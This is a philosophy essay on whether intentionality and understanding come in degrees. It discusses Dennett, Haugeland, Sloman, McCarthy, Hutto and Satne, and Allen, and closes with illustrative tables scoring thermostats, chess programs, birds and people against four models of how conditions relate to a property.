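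Dennett objects that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give a state a function of its own, a species' history should be able to do so too. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn why that is useful. Dretske accepted that, on his view, no beliefs are innate. His position is consistent, but it probably overstates the importance of the difference between learning and evolution.

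### Whether natural selection has any meaning to pass on

Dennett himself raises the objection that genes, unlike the robot's designer, can't plan anything, asking "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He grants that genes are only the beneficiaries of the design process, and says that the designer, if there is one, is natural selection, which he calls "Mother Nature".

Natural selection has no foresight, but Dennett thinks it is sensitive to reasons. Hearts pump blood and also make a sound, but they spread because they pump blood. When biologists say what hearts were "selected for", they therefore distinguish between two properties that every heart has, much as a woman's hope can distinguish Jones from the Mad Strangler even though they are the same man. Dennett also discusses enzymes that help cells build proteins and must tell similar amino acids apart. These enzymes correct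 their own errors, and the overall error rate in living cells is only about one in 3,000. An enzyme cannot understand what an error is, but there is still a reason why it removes errors.

Fodor and Ernie Lepore made fun of this with a story about "Father Erosion". They asked why, if a story about Mother Nature justifies finding functions in biology, theirs shouldn't justify finding them in ecology. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that he had been explaining his view, not trying to prove it. Biologists can't say that an eagle's wings are for flying without mentioning reasons that aren't anybody's. The two stories also differ in a relevant way, since a valley whose shape works well doesn't leave descendants that resemble it.

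That answers Fodor and Lepore's joke, but it gives Dennett only functions, and a heart has a function without being about anything. To show that people's intentionality is derivative, he needs natural selection to have intentionality already. If it has none, people don't get theirs from something that already has it, so by the usual definition their intentionality is original, however much evolution contributed to it.

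Dennett says that the intentionality of natural selection is "just as real" as ours. He also says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, so he doesn't quite think that nothing has it. But in the same essay he says that natural selection involves no representation at all. He therefore needs a kind of aboutness without representation, and his evidence for it is mainly that we can't freely swap descriptions in statements about what selection favoured. This is weak evidence, because the same is true of statements about laws of nature.

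Another reply is that people's intentionality is derived from evolution only in the causal sense, not in the conceptual sense that Horst distinguishes from it. A child's height comes partly from the parents' genes, but the child still has that height in its own right. Similarly, evolution might explain how people came to have thoughts without being part of what it is to have a thought.

Dennett says that what a shopping list in someone's head means depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes, just as it does for a list on paper. But he also warns against relying too much on origins. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. A panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone, but it works so well as a thumb that its job is obvious. If what a thing does well is a better guide to its purpose than its history is, we should look for the purposes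 of a person's thoughts mainly in that person's life, and evolution matters less than the robot story suggests.

Dennett's doubts about "deeper facts" don't depend on the word "derived". If a thought's meaning depends on what the thought is for, then its meaning is unsettled whenever there is no fact about what it is for. Dennett adds that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Saul Kripke, discussing a puzzle of Wittgenstein's, wrote that it would be bizarre if people had no direct access to what they mean by "plus". But someone can know that they mean plus and not minus, even if other questions about what they mean have no answer.

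### "Sorta" understanding

If people's thoughts and the coin detector's states get their meaning in the same way, something else must explain the enormous difference between them. Dennett thinks the explanation is mainly how much each can do. He places a newly hatched cuckoo and a murderer who knows what he is doing, and why, at opposite ends of a range. He asks to what extent the reason for the cuckoo's behaviour is the cuckoo's own, whereas Dretske thought a reason could not be partly a creature's own.

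Dennett describes the whole range using the intentional stance, which he set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In a passage that Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he calls anything an intentional system if the stance works for it, and says this is a practical matter that doesn't depend on whether the thing "really" has beliefs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises a later essay in which he says belief is perfectly objective but one can discern it only by taking the stance.

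Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a sailboat's centre of gravity by taking the boat apart, but a low one helps the boat stay upright. He thinks it would be silly to conclude that boats don't really have centres of gravity, and just as silly to conclude from his view that people don't really have beliefs.

By 2012 Dennett was using the word "sorta" for simpler cases. His Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* starts from the time when "computer" meant a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing worked out how to break those calculations into steps so simple that they needed no understanding. A clerk who can't tell 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance can compare them digit by digit, and so can a machine.

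Dennett then builds back up from these steps. A computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, since it reliably adds on command. At a higher level, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. The word lets an engineer rely on what a part does while building the next level, without thinking about how the part does it. Eventually, he says, the parts are intelligent enough to make up a system that deserves to be called comprehending. He said in 2012 that robots had not yet reached that level, so he doesn't use "sorta" to mean that a machine understands as people do.

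Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, object to this way of talking about parts. They think psychological words make sense only for a whole animal, as Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. On their view, Ann decides what to have for lunch, but no region of her brain does. Dennett can reply that this is why he says "sorta". But it isn't clear whether a part that sorta understands has a little understanding, or has something else that understanding is made of. Dennett's comparison with apes has the same problem. He says there is no principled line between an ape and a "sorta ape", its not-quite-ape ancestor. But he doesn't call an apple a sorta ape, even though he says that apes and apples consist of the same basic ingredients.

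His clearest example is a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" but may have only a vague idea of what doctors do. A Big Think transcript uses a similar example and adds that the child may not know the difference between a doctor and a quack. According to the transcript, belief comes in degrees because comprehension does, and these are not degrees of conviction. A child can be completely certain that Daddy is a doctor and still only sorta understand it.

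### What comes in degrees

The child has less competence than an adult, and "sorta" usually refers to this. An adult who believes that someone is a doctor can draw conclusions about their training, ask them about a rash and be suspicious if they prescribe crystals. A five-year-old can do much less with the belief. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a condition on how much a system must do before we should explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that it wants food brings them together. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because a single physical explanation, the bending of a strip, covers everything it does.

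An attribution can also fit a system more or less well. Dennett recommends attributing the proposition that comes closest to what the person can do with the state. If a man sees a cow but misses some important consequences of there being a cow, it may be better to say that he believes something else. Fodor and Lepore thought we could identify beliefs one at a time and then find out how often people reason well with them. Attributing beliefs would then be useful even if people drew an obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. But suppose someone insists that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, yet denies that the match is off. Dennett says that nothing could be better evidence that the person hasn't understood one of the sentences. This makes it hard to count failures of reasoning separately from failures to have the belief, although the person might just be muddled.

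A system's fit with its environment can change while the system stays the same. Many animals have brain circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg says that in nature such a pattern nearly always comes from another animal facing the viewer, so the signal means something like "someone is looking at you". Dennett accepts this reading, though he thinks no principle settles whether the signal is more exactly about a predator, a rival or a mate. The circuit would be less reliable near a church with a symmetrical front, because it would give more false alarms, but Dennett doesn't say that its signal would be any less about something.

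Determinacy is also different from how much a system can do. When the vending machine is working in the United States, its owners' purposes make it fairly determinate that it detects quarters, although the machine can do almost nothing. The people who say "glug" can do all sorts of things with their thoughts about the gas, but the meaning of the word is unsettled. Greater abilities often rule out some interpretations, and these people could settle the meaning by learning chemistry. But Dennett's examples don't show that indeterminate content is a low degree of intentionality.

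### Haugeland's mousetrap

Haugeland thought that the intentional stance makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, describes an objection from Haugeland's 1990 paper. One can say that a mousetrap wants to kill a mouse, believes that a mouse is within reach, and believes that snapping will kill it. These attributions predict quite well what the trap will do.

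The Cautious Ally's condition would exclude the mousetrap, since one explanation in terms of a spring and a catch covers everything it does. But Veit reports that Dennett wrote in 2009 that there is "no theoretically motivated threshold" between literal and merely "as if" cases. So Dennett can say that the mousetrap is an extremely poor example of a believer and that talking about its beliefs is pointless, but not that it fails to meet some minimum requirement.

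Ruling out mousetraps wouldn't satisfy Haugeland, who denies that even a cat understands what its "beliefs" are supposed to be about. He and Dennett disagree partly over what recognition is. Dennett explained in 1993 that by "recognition" he had meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently, and he admitted that a more modest word might have been better. The vending machine recognises quarters in this sense. In Haugeland's sense, someone who recognises a rook also knows what rooks can't do, and cares if this one seems to do it.

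Dennett expects that enough simple abilities, organised in the right way, will amount to understanding. Haugeland would say that nobody gets from reacting to things to taking responsibility for mistakes just by adding more reactions. Understanding emerged gradually, but that doesn't settle the disagreement. Every adult who cares about getting things right was once a newborn who didn't, and the change probably didn't happen on any single day. So Haugeland could accept nearly everything Dennett says about gradual development and still insist that commitment is what has to develop, and that predicting a system's behaviour well doesn't show that the system has it.

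### If nothing has content at all

A more radical view is that neither people nor machines have intentionality. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg holds this view, and Veit defends it as "global content eliminativism". It goes further than the view of Paul and Patricia Churchland, who deny that people have beliefs and desires as we usually think of them but could still allow that a community's language has content. According to Veit, if there is no original intentionality, there is no derivative intentionality either. The printed sentence about Napoleon isn't really about him, and a fuel gauge isn't about fuel.

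Rosenberg's main reason, which is close to one of Dennett's, is that all the facts about someone's brain fail to determine a unique proposition that any of its states expresses. Dennett concludes that content is sometimes indeterminate, whereas Rosenberg concludes that there isn't any. They seem to disagree about how wrong people can be about content before we should say that it doesn't exist. Physicists still held that atoms exist after finding out that they can be split, and Dennett in effect does the same with beliefs, giving up only the assumption that their content is always definite. Rosenberg needs a reason for thinking that definite content is essential to beliefs, especially as it can be definite that "glug" doesn't mean water even if it's indefinite whether it means methane or hydrocarbons in general.

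Veit also appeals to neuroscience. When the brain stores a memory, it rewires connections between neurons or switches on genes that produce new ones, and Rosenberg says it "does everything without thinking about anything at all". Veit adds that neuroscientists often use "representation" loosely, for a correlation or similarity between brain activity and something else. But brain states could have content even if an explanation doesn't need to mention it. A chemist can fully describe the ink and paper of a ten-pound note without mentioning money, and the note is still money.

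Attempts since the 1980s to explain content in scientific terms have also failed, and Veit thinks eliminativism should therefore be the default. Dennett replied, in conversation, by comparing Rosenberg to Antoine Magnan, who argued in 1934 that the laws of air resistance make it impossible for bees to fly. Veit answers that something can seem obvious and still be false. That is true, but we have more reason to believe that people think about things than to believe that any particular theory of how they do it must work.

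The most serious objection is that the view can't be stated. If it is right, the sentence "nothing has content" has no content, and nobody who accepts the view believes it in the ordinary sense. Veit replies that the objection assumes a notion of truth that depends on content, and that eliminativists might develop another. Rosenberg admits that they need one. Until someone provides it, it is hard to know what accepting eliminativism would involve.

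Eliminativism also changes what "partial intentionality" could mean. On this view neither a cat nor a chemist has any intentionality, so the cat can't have less of it, and meeting some of the conditions for intentionality brings a thing no closer to having it than meeting none. But people who talk about partial intentionality may have noticed a real difference. Chemists who believed in phlogiston called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" and thought that ordinary air contained some phlogiston. They were right that candles burn better in oxygen, and how well a candle burns does vary by degree, but they were wrong to explain the variation by the amount of phlogiston in the air.

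An eliminativist could say something similar about the intentional stance, which is more useful for a chess computer than for a mousetrap. Calling the computer's intentionality "partial" would then describe how useful it is to pretend that the computer has beliefs. This usefulness depends on who is predicting as well as on the computer. Someone playing against a chess program may have no better way to predict its next move than to pretend that it wants to win, whereas a programmer with the code and enough time could predict the move without pretending.

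## The view that intentionality is a bundle of separable conditions

Haugeland's later account makes genuine aboutness depend on commitment, and Searle's makes it depend on a capacity for consciousness, so on both accounts a single condition decides whether a system qualifies. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher working on AI at the University of Sussex, denied that any single condition decides this. He thought that the ordinary word "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, and that different people, animals and machines can have different ones.

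Sloman agrees with Searle that behaviour isn't enough for understanding. Suppose a programmer with extraordinary foresight listed every question that anyone was going to ask a machine, with a sensible answer beside each. The machine could pass all its tests by looking up the answers, but it couldn't answer any question that wasn't on the list. No finite set of tests can rule this out, so he thinks we have to look at how a machine works before deciding what it understands.

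### Sloman's list

Sloman asks when a person, animal or machine uses symbols to refer to things in some world. The symbols needn't be words, and the system needn't use them to communicate. He thinks using symbols internally, to store information or make plans, comes before using them to talk to others. His conditions are "prototypical", meaning that clear cases of understanding typically meet them, not that each is necessary. The table gives his conditions and his verdicts on the computers of 1985.

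| Condition | Did computers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Simple symbols combine into complex ones by rules | Yes |
| Some symbols stand for objects, others for properties, relations or actions | Yes, for things inside the machine |
| Some of the objects are abstract, such as numbers | Yes |
| What a complex symbol expresses depends on its parts and structure | Yes, as in arithmetical expressions |
| The system can compare, copy and change its symbols | Yes |
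| Some symbols express "if" | Yes in instructions, but not in statements in the simplest languages |
| The system can tell true formulas from false ones by examining its world | Yes for its own memory, though what makes a value "true" is a puzzle |
| It can find and correct errors in what it has stored | Some AI programs could |
| One symbol can serve as a question, an instruction or a statement | Only partly, without an AI planning program |
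| It can draw inferences | AI programs could, in a limited way |
| It can extend its language | Many could, but not by forming deep new concepts |
| It can represent goals and possibilities | Planning programs could, in simple ways |
| It can communicate with others | Sloman sets this aside |

Numbers in a computer illustrate how little some of these conditions require. Sloman says that a symbol refers to a number, for the machine, if the machine uses it in the way characteristic of counting and adding. He thinks this is close to the core of a young child's understanding of number words, which the child memorises as a sequence and uses in counting games.

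Using one symbol for several purposes is harder. A robot can use "the door is shut" as something to check, bring about or remember. Machine code could use a formula as a question, as in "if the door is shut, stop", but it usually had no way to express the instruction "make it true that the door is shut". Planning programs could handle such instructions in simple cases.

### How an address refers to a location

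Sloman says that, for a simple computer U, a symbol S refers to an object O if "S makes U's activities relate to or involve O". A computer's memory consists of numbered locations, each holding a pattern that the machine can read or change. Suppose location 500 holds a 7 and the machine carries out the instruction "add 1 to the contents of 500". Location 500 then holds an 8. By Sloman's definition, the address 500 refers to that location because it determines where the machine reads and writes. Similarly, the code for "add" denotes adding because it makes the machine add.

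Suppose a theatre uses location 500 to record how many seats are unsold. The 8 stored there is about seats only because the theatre's staff use it that way. If they started counting umbrellas instead, nothing in the machine would have to change. But if everyone who knew about the machine died overnight and it kept running, the address would still direct it to the same location. A label on a filing cabinet, by contrast, guides a clerk but makes no difference to what the cabinet does.

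This is why Sloman says the machine doesn't interpret its symbols "merely derivatively". Engineers gave the address its role, but that alone doesn't make its meaning borrowed, any more than schooling makes a pupil's beliefs borrowed. The address's meaning no longer seems to depend on anyone's interpretation.

The example works less well as a case of representation that can be wrong. Suppose a fault sends the machine to location 501 when the address in the instruction is 500. If an address refers to whatever location it makes the machine use, then "500" refers to location 501 here, and the machine hasn't made a mistake. Sloman could reply that reference depends on what a symbol systematically does, so a single fault doesn't change it. But this only shows that the fault is unusual, which isn't enough to make it a mistake.

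If an engineer permanently swapped the connections of memory addresses 500 and 501, so that each led to the other's location, every program would run exactly as before. It would be more natural to say that the two addresses had exchanged referents than that the machine was now constantly mistaken about its memory.

Other conditions on the list help with this. Suppose the machine stores each number twice and compares the copies whenever it needs them. If a fault sends one copy to the wrong place, the copies will conflict, and the machine can detect and correct this without a person pointing it out. Haugeland would still say that a conflict counts as a mistake only for someone committed to getting things right. But the machine now treats some of its own records as unreliable, which it couldn't do with addresses alone.

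### Truth and motives

Engineers say 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". An "and" circuit outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If we reverse the labels, so that 1 means "false", the same circuit's output is false only when both inputs are false, which makes it an "or" circuit. Sloman points out that all the logic these circuits carry out has this symmetry. The machine's formal operations therefore give no more reason to read 1 as "true" than as "false".

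He looks for what else could make the difference. A machine might check its stored statements and reject some of them, so that "true" was linked to passing the checks. Or it might store only the statements it accepts, and then it wouldn't need a symbol for "true". But he thinks the deepest difference comes from having motives.

Suppose a robot has the goal of recharging itself and has stored the statement "the charger is in the kitchen". If the statement is true, plans based on it will usually get the robot to its charger, and if it's false, they usually won't. Sloman warns that the connection between truth and success isn't simple, because the robot might be right about the charger but wrong about the stairs on the way, and fall and break.

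So the conditions aren't completely separable, because giving a machine motives affects what it means for the machine's other symbols to be true.

Sloman says that storing information, drawing conclusions and carrying out instructions leave out a major part of human understanding, which is that what we understand matters to us. For information to matter to a machine, the machine would need desires and preferences of its own. Planning programs already had goals, but people supplied them. A machine with its own desires would need parts that create new goals and parts that choose between competing goals. If its desires had developed through years of experience, it would be hard to insist that they were really the programmer's.

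Sloman thinks that without all this, a machine could still understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but that nobody should put it in charge of a large company or a group of children. In 1981 Haugeland considered the possibility that machines can't mean anything because they don't care about anything. For Sloman, a machine that doesn't care lacks an important part of understanding but may have other parts.

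### Things outside the machine

A memory location is part of the machine, so the machine can use an address to affect it directly. The Tower of London is outside the machine, and nothing can now affect Julius Caesar. Sloman thinks a system can refer to such things partly through the connections among its own symbols, which restrict what the symbols could be about.

He takes the idea from axioms in geometry. The axiom that any two points lie on exactly one line leaves "point" and "line" undefined, so it also fits some things that have nothing to do with geometry. If Ann, Bob and Carol form three different committees of two, any two people share exactly one committee, so the people can count as "points" and the committees as "lines". If we add the axiom that every line contains infinitely many points, the committees no longer fit. Each new axiom can rule out more interpretations, though several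 may always remain.

Sloman argues that someone blind from birth can attach much the same meanings to colour words as sighted people do. Much of what "red" means comes from its connections with words like "surface" and "stripe", which a blind person understands too. Action can similarly restrict meaning. If a robot uses an internal structure to guide its movements and predict the results, its predictions would be correct only in some environments.

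But connections among symbols can't by themselves make a thought be about the Tower of London rather than another building just like it. Sloman says that this requires some causal link. He imagines one program with cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal for exchanging text, and a second that has only the terminal but is otherwise the same, except that it lacks what is needed to operate the cameras and arms. He thinks the second program can refer to the same world as the first, as a blind and paralysed person can who still talks and listens. It is linked to the Tower through the people it talks to, much as a palaeontologist is linked to a dinosaur through fossils. A thinker without any causal links could think only about a possible world of a certain kind, not about ours.

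Causal links reduce ambiguity but, in Sloman's view, never fully remove it. He says that a symbol introduced by a few axioms has only a "partial meaning", and that some sentences containing it have no definite conditions for being true or false. He thinks this indeterminacy of content affects scientists' concepts too. It therefore isn't a reason to say that a machine's symbols are less about things than a physicist's.

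### Mechanism without meaning?

Critics can accept that all these mechanisms are useful but deny that any of them amounts to meaning. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* applies this objection to traditional AI. A symbol must be causally connected to what it represents, but that connection isn't enough. A thermostat's metal strip is causally connected to the temperature, yet it seems to represent it for us and not for the thermostat.

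The paper's other example is a kind of program that is supposed to have beliefs, desires and intentions. It searches a library of plans for one that would achieve a goal, and once it activates a plan, its designers say it has an intention. Nothing in this description shows that the program represents anything. If the designers had called the goals "type 1 items" and the plans "type 2 items", the program would have worked the same way.

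The AI researcher Drew McDermott was sceptical about this too. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?* (1983) describes a robot whose sensors produce the expression CAR-COMING when a car approaches. The robot derives an instruction to jump from this expression, and it jumps. We could interpret CAR-COMING as "rice pudding present", but then the sensors would nearly always be wrong. The usual interpretation is better because, under it, the sensors, inferences and movements work properly most of the time. But McDermott says the interpretation is only a tool for explaining the robot and plays no part in how the robot works. He thinks it is "futile to ask for more".

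That is plausible for the car, which is outside the robot. It is less plausible for the memory address, because what the address refers to is part of the mechanism. If someone removes location 500, the machine will stop working properly however anyone interprets it.

Sloman answers the general objection by challenging critics to say exactly what is missing. He refuses to discuss mysteries or a special mental substance that nobody can analyse. He also thinks it is misleading to compare a machine's understanding to a simulated tornado. A simulated tornado won't make anyone wet, but a robot can obey orders and teach people things, so people can deal with it much as they would with someone who understood.

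The challenge is fair, but "precisely" may ask for too much. Long before anyone knew about the structure of atoms, people could tell gold from fool's gold using a test that gave different results for the two, such as weighing them. There is such a test for the address, because a person can be wrong about which location holds a number and the address, by itself, can't be. So the objection succeeds against the simplest case. It's harder to say what test would distinguish a person from a machine that met every condition on the list, including having motives.

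Sloman expects some people to focus on their own pain and keep asking whether a machine really has *this*. He compares them to someone who points at a place in empty space and asks whether their finger will be in "this location" in five minutes, without saying relative to what. He thinks the question about the machine calls for a decision about how to treat it. This seems wrong about pain, since most people would want to know whether a machine was suffering before deciding how to treat it.

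### No right subset, and no smooth scale

Sloman says it's pointless to ask which combination of conditions is the right one for real understanding. People learn the word from cases in which the conditions nearly always occur together, so their use of it probably doesn't settle what to say when only some of the conditions are met. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a similar view about belief, on which a being with some but not all of a typical believer's dispositions is a borderline believer. A typical believer's dispositions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an artificial system that wasn't conscious could be a borderline case at best.

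Sloman later also rejected the idea that understanding fades away gradually, as red fades into orange, even if there's no right place to draw the line. He argued that the cases don't form a smooth continuum, because many changes in a system's design are jumps.

Conditional instructions are a simple example. A program without them goes through the same steps whatever the data. With a single instruction of the form "if this location holds zero, go back to the start", the number of steps can depend on the data. A machine either has such an instruction or it doesn't. Some abilities improve gradually once they exist, as when a program gets better at correcting errors, but the program still had to go from having no way to correct them to having one.

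Dennett's idea of "sorta" believing also avoids a single boundary, but it suggests that the steps are small and similar. Sloman sees many boundaries of different kinds, and no reason to treat any one of them as the boundary between understanding and its absence. Systems can also cross them in different orders. For example, a planning program from 1985 could examine and alter its internal symbols despite having no wants of its own, while it isn't clear that dogs, which do have wants, can do this.

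### Sims and degrees

Sims, who counts the yeast's preparations for a shortage of glucose as weak intentionality, does propose a continuum. He is replying to Fred Adams, who thinks that a state is cognitive only if it has the kind of content that concepts have. At the weak end, having the content guarantees the action. When the bacterium *E. coli* detects more glucose in one direction, it immediately starts to tumble less. At the strong end, someone can believe for years that black widow spiders are poisonous without ever meeting one, and then be more careful on a visit to Los Angeles.

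Some of the differences between these cases are matters of degree. States can depend more or less on current stimulation of the organism, and can guide behaviour over longer or shorter periods.

But the scale has a lower limit. Sims says that simply correcting a departure from a set level doesn't count. An organism has to disturb its present balance for the sake of a better one later, as the yeast does by spending energy before the glucose runs out. His account is about living things, but an ordinary thermostat would also fail this test, because it responds only to the present temperature. Sims allows that some organisms may fail it too and be "mere reactors".

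There may be a jump near the top as well. A person can believe that one of their own beliefs is false, which doesn't look like more of what yeast does. Sims also says that weak intentionality belongs to the whole organism and strong intentionality to its mental states. He may be right that the strong kind evolved from the weak kind and still depends on it. But flying birds evolved from animals that ran, and flying isn't a strong form of running, so the evolutionary story doesn't establish that yeast and people have different amounts of the same property.

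### Hutto and Satne's two stages

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, distinguish intentionality with content from intentionality without it, instead of treating intentionality as a matter of degree. On their view, natural selection and learning can make an organism respond to some things and not others. The organism is then directed at the things it responds to, without representing them as being any particular way.

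This would change the dispute between Haugeland and Toribio over the bird that rejects a harmless yellow butterfly. If the bird is directed at such butterflies without content, it hasn't represented the butterfly as poisonous or as yellow, so the question of whether it is mistaken doesn't arise.

The proposal is also meant to explain where content came from. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Erik Myin discuss three claims that cause trouble together:

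- Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
- Cognition requires intentionality.
- Intentionality requires representational content.

If all three are true, social practices can't explain the origin of content, because nobody could have taken part in them without already having content. Hutto and Myin reject the last claim. On their view, creatures with only contentless "Ur-intentionality" could have developed the practices from which content came. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* connects the change with language, which makes full semantic content possible. Ur-intentionality is an earlier stage rather than a lesser degree of content, so a creature at that stage is directed at things without having any content.

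In *Being Clear on Content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) objects that this leaves out a kind of representational content central to cognitive science, which needn't involve beliefs or desires. For example, a scientist might explain a rat's wrong turn by saying that a map in its brain puts the food in the wrong place. The map has content because it can be inaccurate, but the explanation doesn't require the rat to have a language or opinions.

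*Behaviourism Redux* makes a more basic objection, that people have already tried to do without content and failed. It is hard to explain why selective responses amount to directedness at all. Litmus paper responds selectively to acid, but Hutto and Satne can exclude it because natural selection didn't give it that response. Natural selection did shape the heart to beat faster in response to adrenaline, though, and it isn't obvious that the heart is directed at adrenaline in any sense that helps to explain thought.

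### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, attributes beliefs to a thermostat, which is much simpler than a rat. He says that it can have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and that its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy adds that it needn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

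McCarthy wanted to consider mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them in a concept of mind. He thought the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". He therefore refused to answer objections that a machine has no mental qualities "unless it also does X".

McCarthy sets conditions on attributing beliefs to a system. Among other things, the beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with what the system observes and help explain how it pursues its goals. He also prefers to attribute as few beliefs as will explain what the system does. Explaining a stone that just lies there requires no beliefs, which is a better reason for treating it differently from a thermostat than the mere feeling that stones can't think.

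McCarthy admits that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he found it useful to do so when his house was too hot upstairs. He considered two explanations: the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. A plumber found that neither thermostat was mistaken. The downstairs controller had been trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

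On his account, systems differ in the range of beliefs they have, not in how fully they have each one. An attribution can meet his criteria more or less well, but the thermostat is supposed to have its few beliefs fully, just as someone with three books owns them as fully as a collector owns thousands.

In a letter to Dennett about "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", McCarthy (1986) argued that machines whose behaviour fits several interpretations are rare. A coded message of reasonable length almost never has two sensible solutions, and he expected the same of a reasonably elaborate robot. He allowed for exceptions where a problem has some symmetry, as in Sloman's puzzle about "true" and "false". Very simple systems can also fit more than one interpretation. When a lamp warms a thermostat's strip, the thermostat may be wrong about the room or right about its strip, and its three beliefs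 are too few to decide between these readings.

### Allen's comparisons

In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (1995), Colin Allen suggests that scientists shouldn't choose between theories of intentionality in advance. Chemists investigated gold by its density, hardness and colour before they knew anything about atomic structure. If they had treated those properties as a strict definition, they might have ruled out some forms of gold before examining them. Allen thinks theories of intentionality can likewise serve as rough classifications, which scientists can revise by comparing people with other animals and machines.

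Different theories suggest different comparisons. If a state is intentional when the system uses it to control behaviour, the tension in a thermostat's metal coil, which varies with the temperature, is intentional because it switches the furnace. The thermostat's plastic casing also expands as the room warms, but that expansion doesn't control anything.

A test based on Millikan's theory instead requires that a correspondence of the same kind helped a system's ancestors to survive. Allen points out that trees can pass this test. When kudu antelope eat an African acacia's leaves, the tree makes more tannin, sometimes enough to kill the antelope. It also releases ethylene, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind increase their own tannin within five to ten minutes. The ethylene counts as a signal about the danger, though few people would say that the trees have minds.

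Allen's most demanding test is whether a system can distinguish how things seem from how they are. A thermostat fails, because it can't tell tension caused by the temperature from tension caused by someone's finger. Vervet monkeys may do better. In one experiment, low-ranking males were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind metal or a one-way mirror. Mothers who had seen bad behaviour were later more aggressive towards the males. After a few such experiences, males that found a one-way mirror in their cage paid more attention to it than to the infant.

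Allen calls this evidence anecdotal but suggestive. The males may have realised that they could be watched even when they didn't seem to be. Or they may just have learned that mirrors come before attacks, which wouldn't require them to distinguish appearance from reality. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations, for example by letting a male look through the mirror from the mother's side to see whether this changed his behaviour.

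Allen proposes a variety of tests without ranking them. He doubts that minds have a single correct basis for comparison, since scientists who want to predict an animal's next move may not need its evolutionary history, while scientists with other aims may. He also accepts that the things the tests pick out may have too little in common for any useful theory to cover them. Cognitive scientists might then give up the category of intentionality, as chemists gave up classifying substances by earth, air, fire and water.

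## Whether meeting some of the conditions gives some of the property

In one of its four senses, "partial intentionality" means that a system meets some conditions and not others. Whether the system also has a lower degree of aboutness depends on how the conditions relate to the property. Someone who has paid five of the six instalments on a car has paid most of the price, but someone with five of the six winning lottery numbers hasn't won most of the jackpot. A planning program from 1985 met several of Sloman's conditions for understanding and missed others, but it doesn't follow that it understood a little.

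### Four models

Suppose an exam has five questions, and every answer is simply right or wrong. An examiner could use the answers in four ways, each of which is a model of how conditions can relate to a property:

- Necessary conditions: a thing has the property only if it meets every condition, so missing one leaves nothing. Candidates pass only if they get all five questions right.
- Cluster: a thing has the property if it meets enough of the conditions, and no single condition is necessary. Any three right answers are a pass, and a candidate with three has passed just as surely as one with five.
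- Weighted score: each condition has a weight, and the amount of the property a thing has is the weight of the conditions it meets divided by the weight of them all. Candidates get a mark, and there is no pass or fail.
- Vague threshold: a thing has the property if it meets clearly enough conditions and lacks it if it meets clearly too few, and in between there is no fact about whether it has it. Five right answers make a good paper and one doesn't, but there may be no fact about whether three do.

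A thing that meets some of the conditions has some of the property only under the weighted score. A borderline case of something isn't necessarily a small amount of it. IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* describes viruses as a borderline case of things that respond selectively to their surroundings. Perception, by contrast, varies in amount, since some animals take in more information per second than others.

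According to Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, a gradable adjective can be combined with expressions like "slightly" and "more than" and describes a property that comes in degrees. "Tall" is gradable, and there is no exact height at which people become tall. "Bent" is also gradable, but a wire with even a slight bend is bent. So knowing that a property comes in degrees is not enough to determine where it begins.

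Haugeland's later account and Searle's both set necessary conditions, though different ones. Some critics of scientific theories of representation also seem to have a minimum in mind. De Souza Filho's *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* describes their complaint that these theories are too liberal and count states as representations when they don't represent anything. But the minimum could be a cluster of conditions, or have a vague boundary.

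### Scoring four systems

The illustrative table below marks four systems on five conditions, with 1 for meeting a condition and 0 for missing it. Several of the marks are open to dispute.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess program | Bird | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds reliably to the world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can be wrong by its own standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the state itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
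| Draws inferences systematically | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a stake in being right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions met | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The bird is one of Haugeland's butterfly-eaters. It gets 0 for error because he denies that it can be wrong about butterflies, though Toribio would give it 1. It gets 1 for having a stake because eating the wrong butterfly could kill it. The four models turn these marks into very different verdicts:

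| Does it have intentionality? | Thermostat | Chess program | Bird | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary conditions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cluster (any three) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted score (equal weights) | 40% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Vague threshold (unsettled at three or four) | No | No fact | No fact | Yes |

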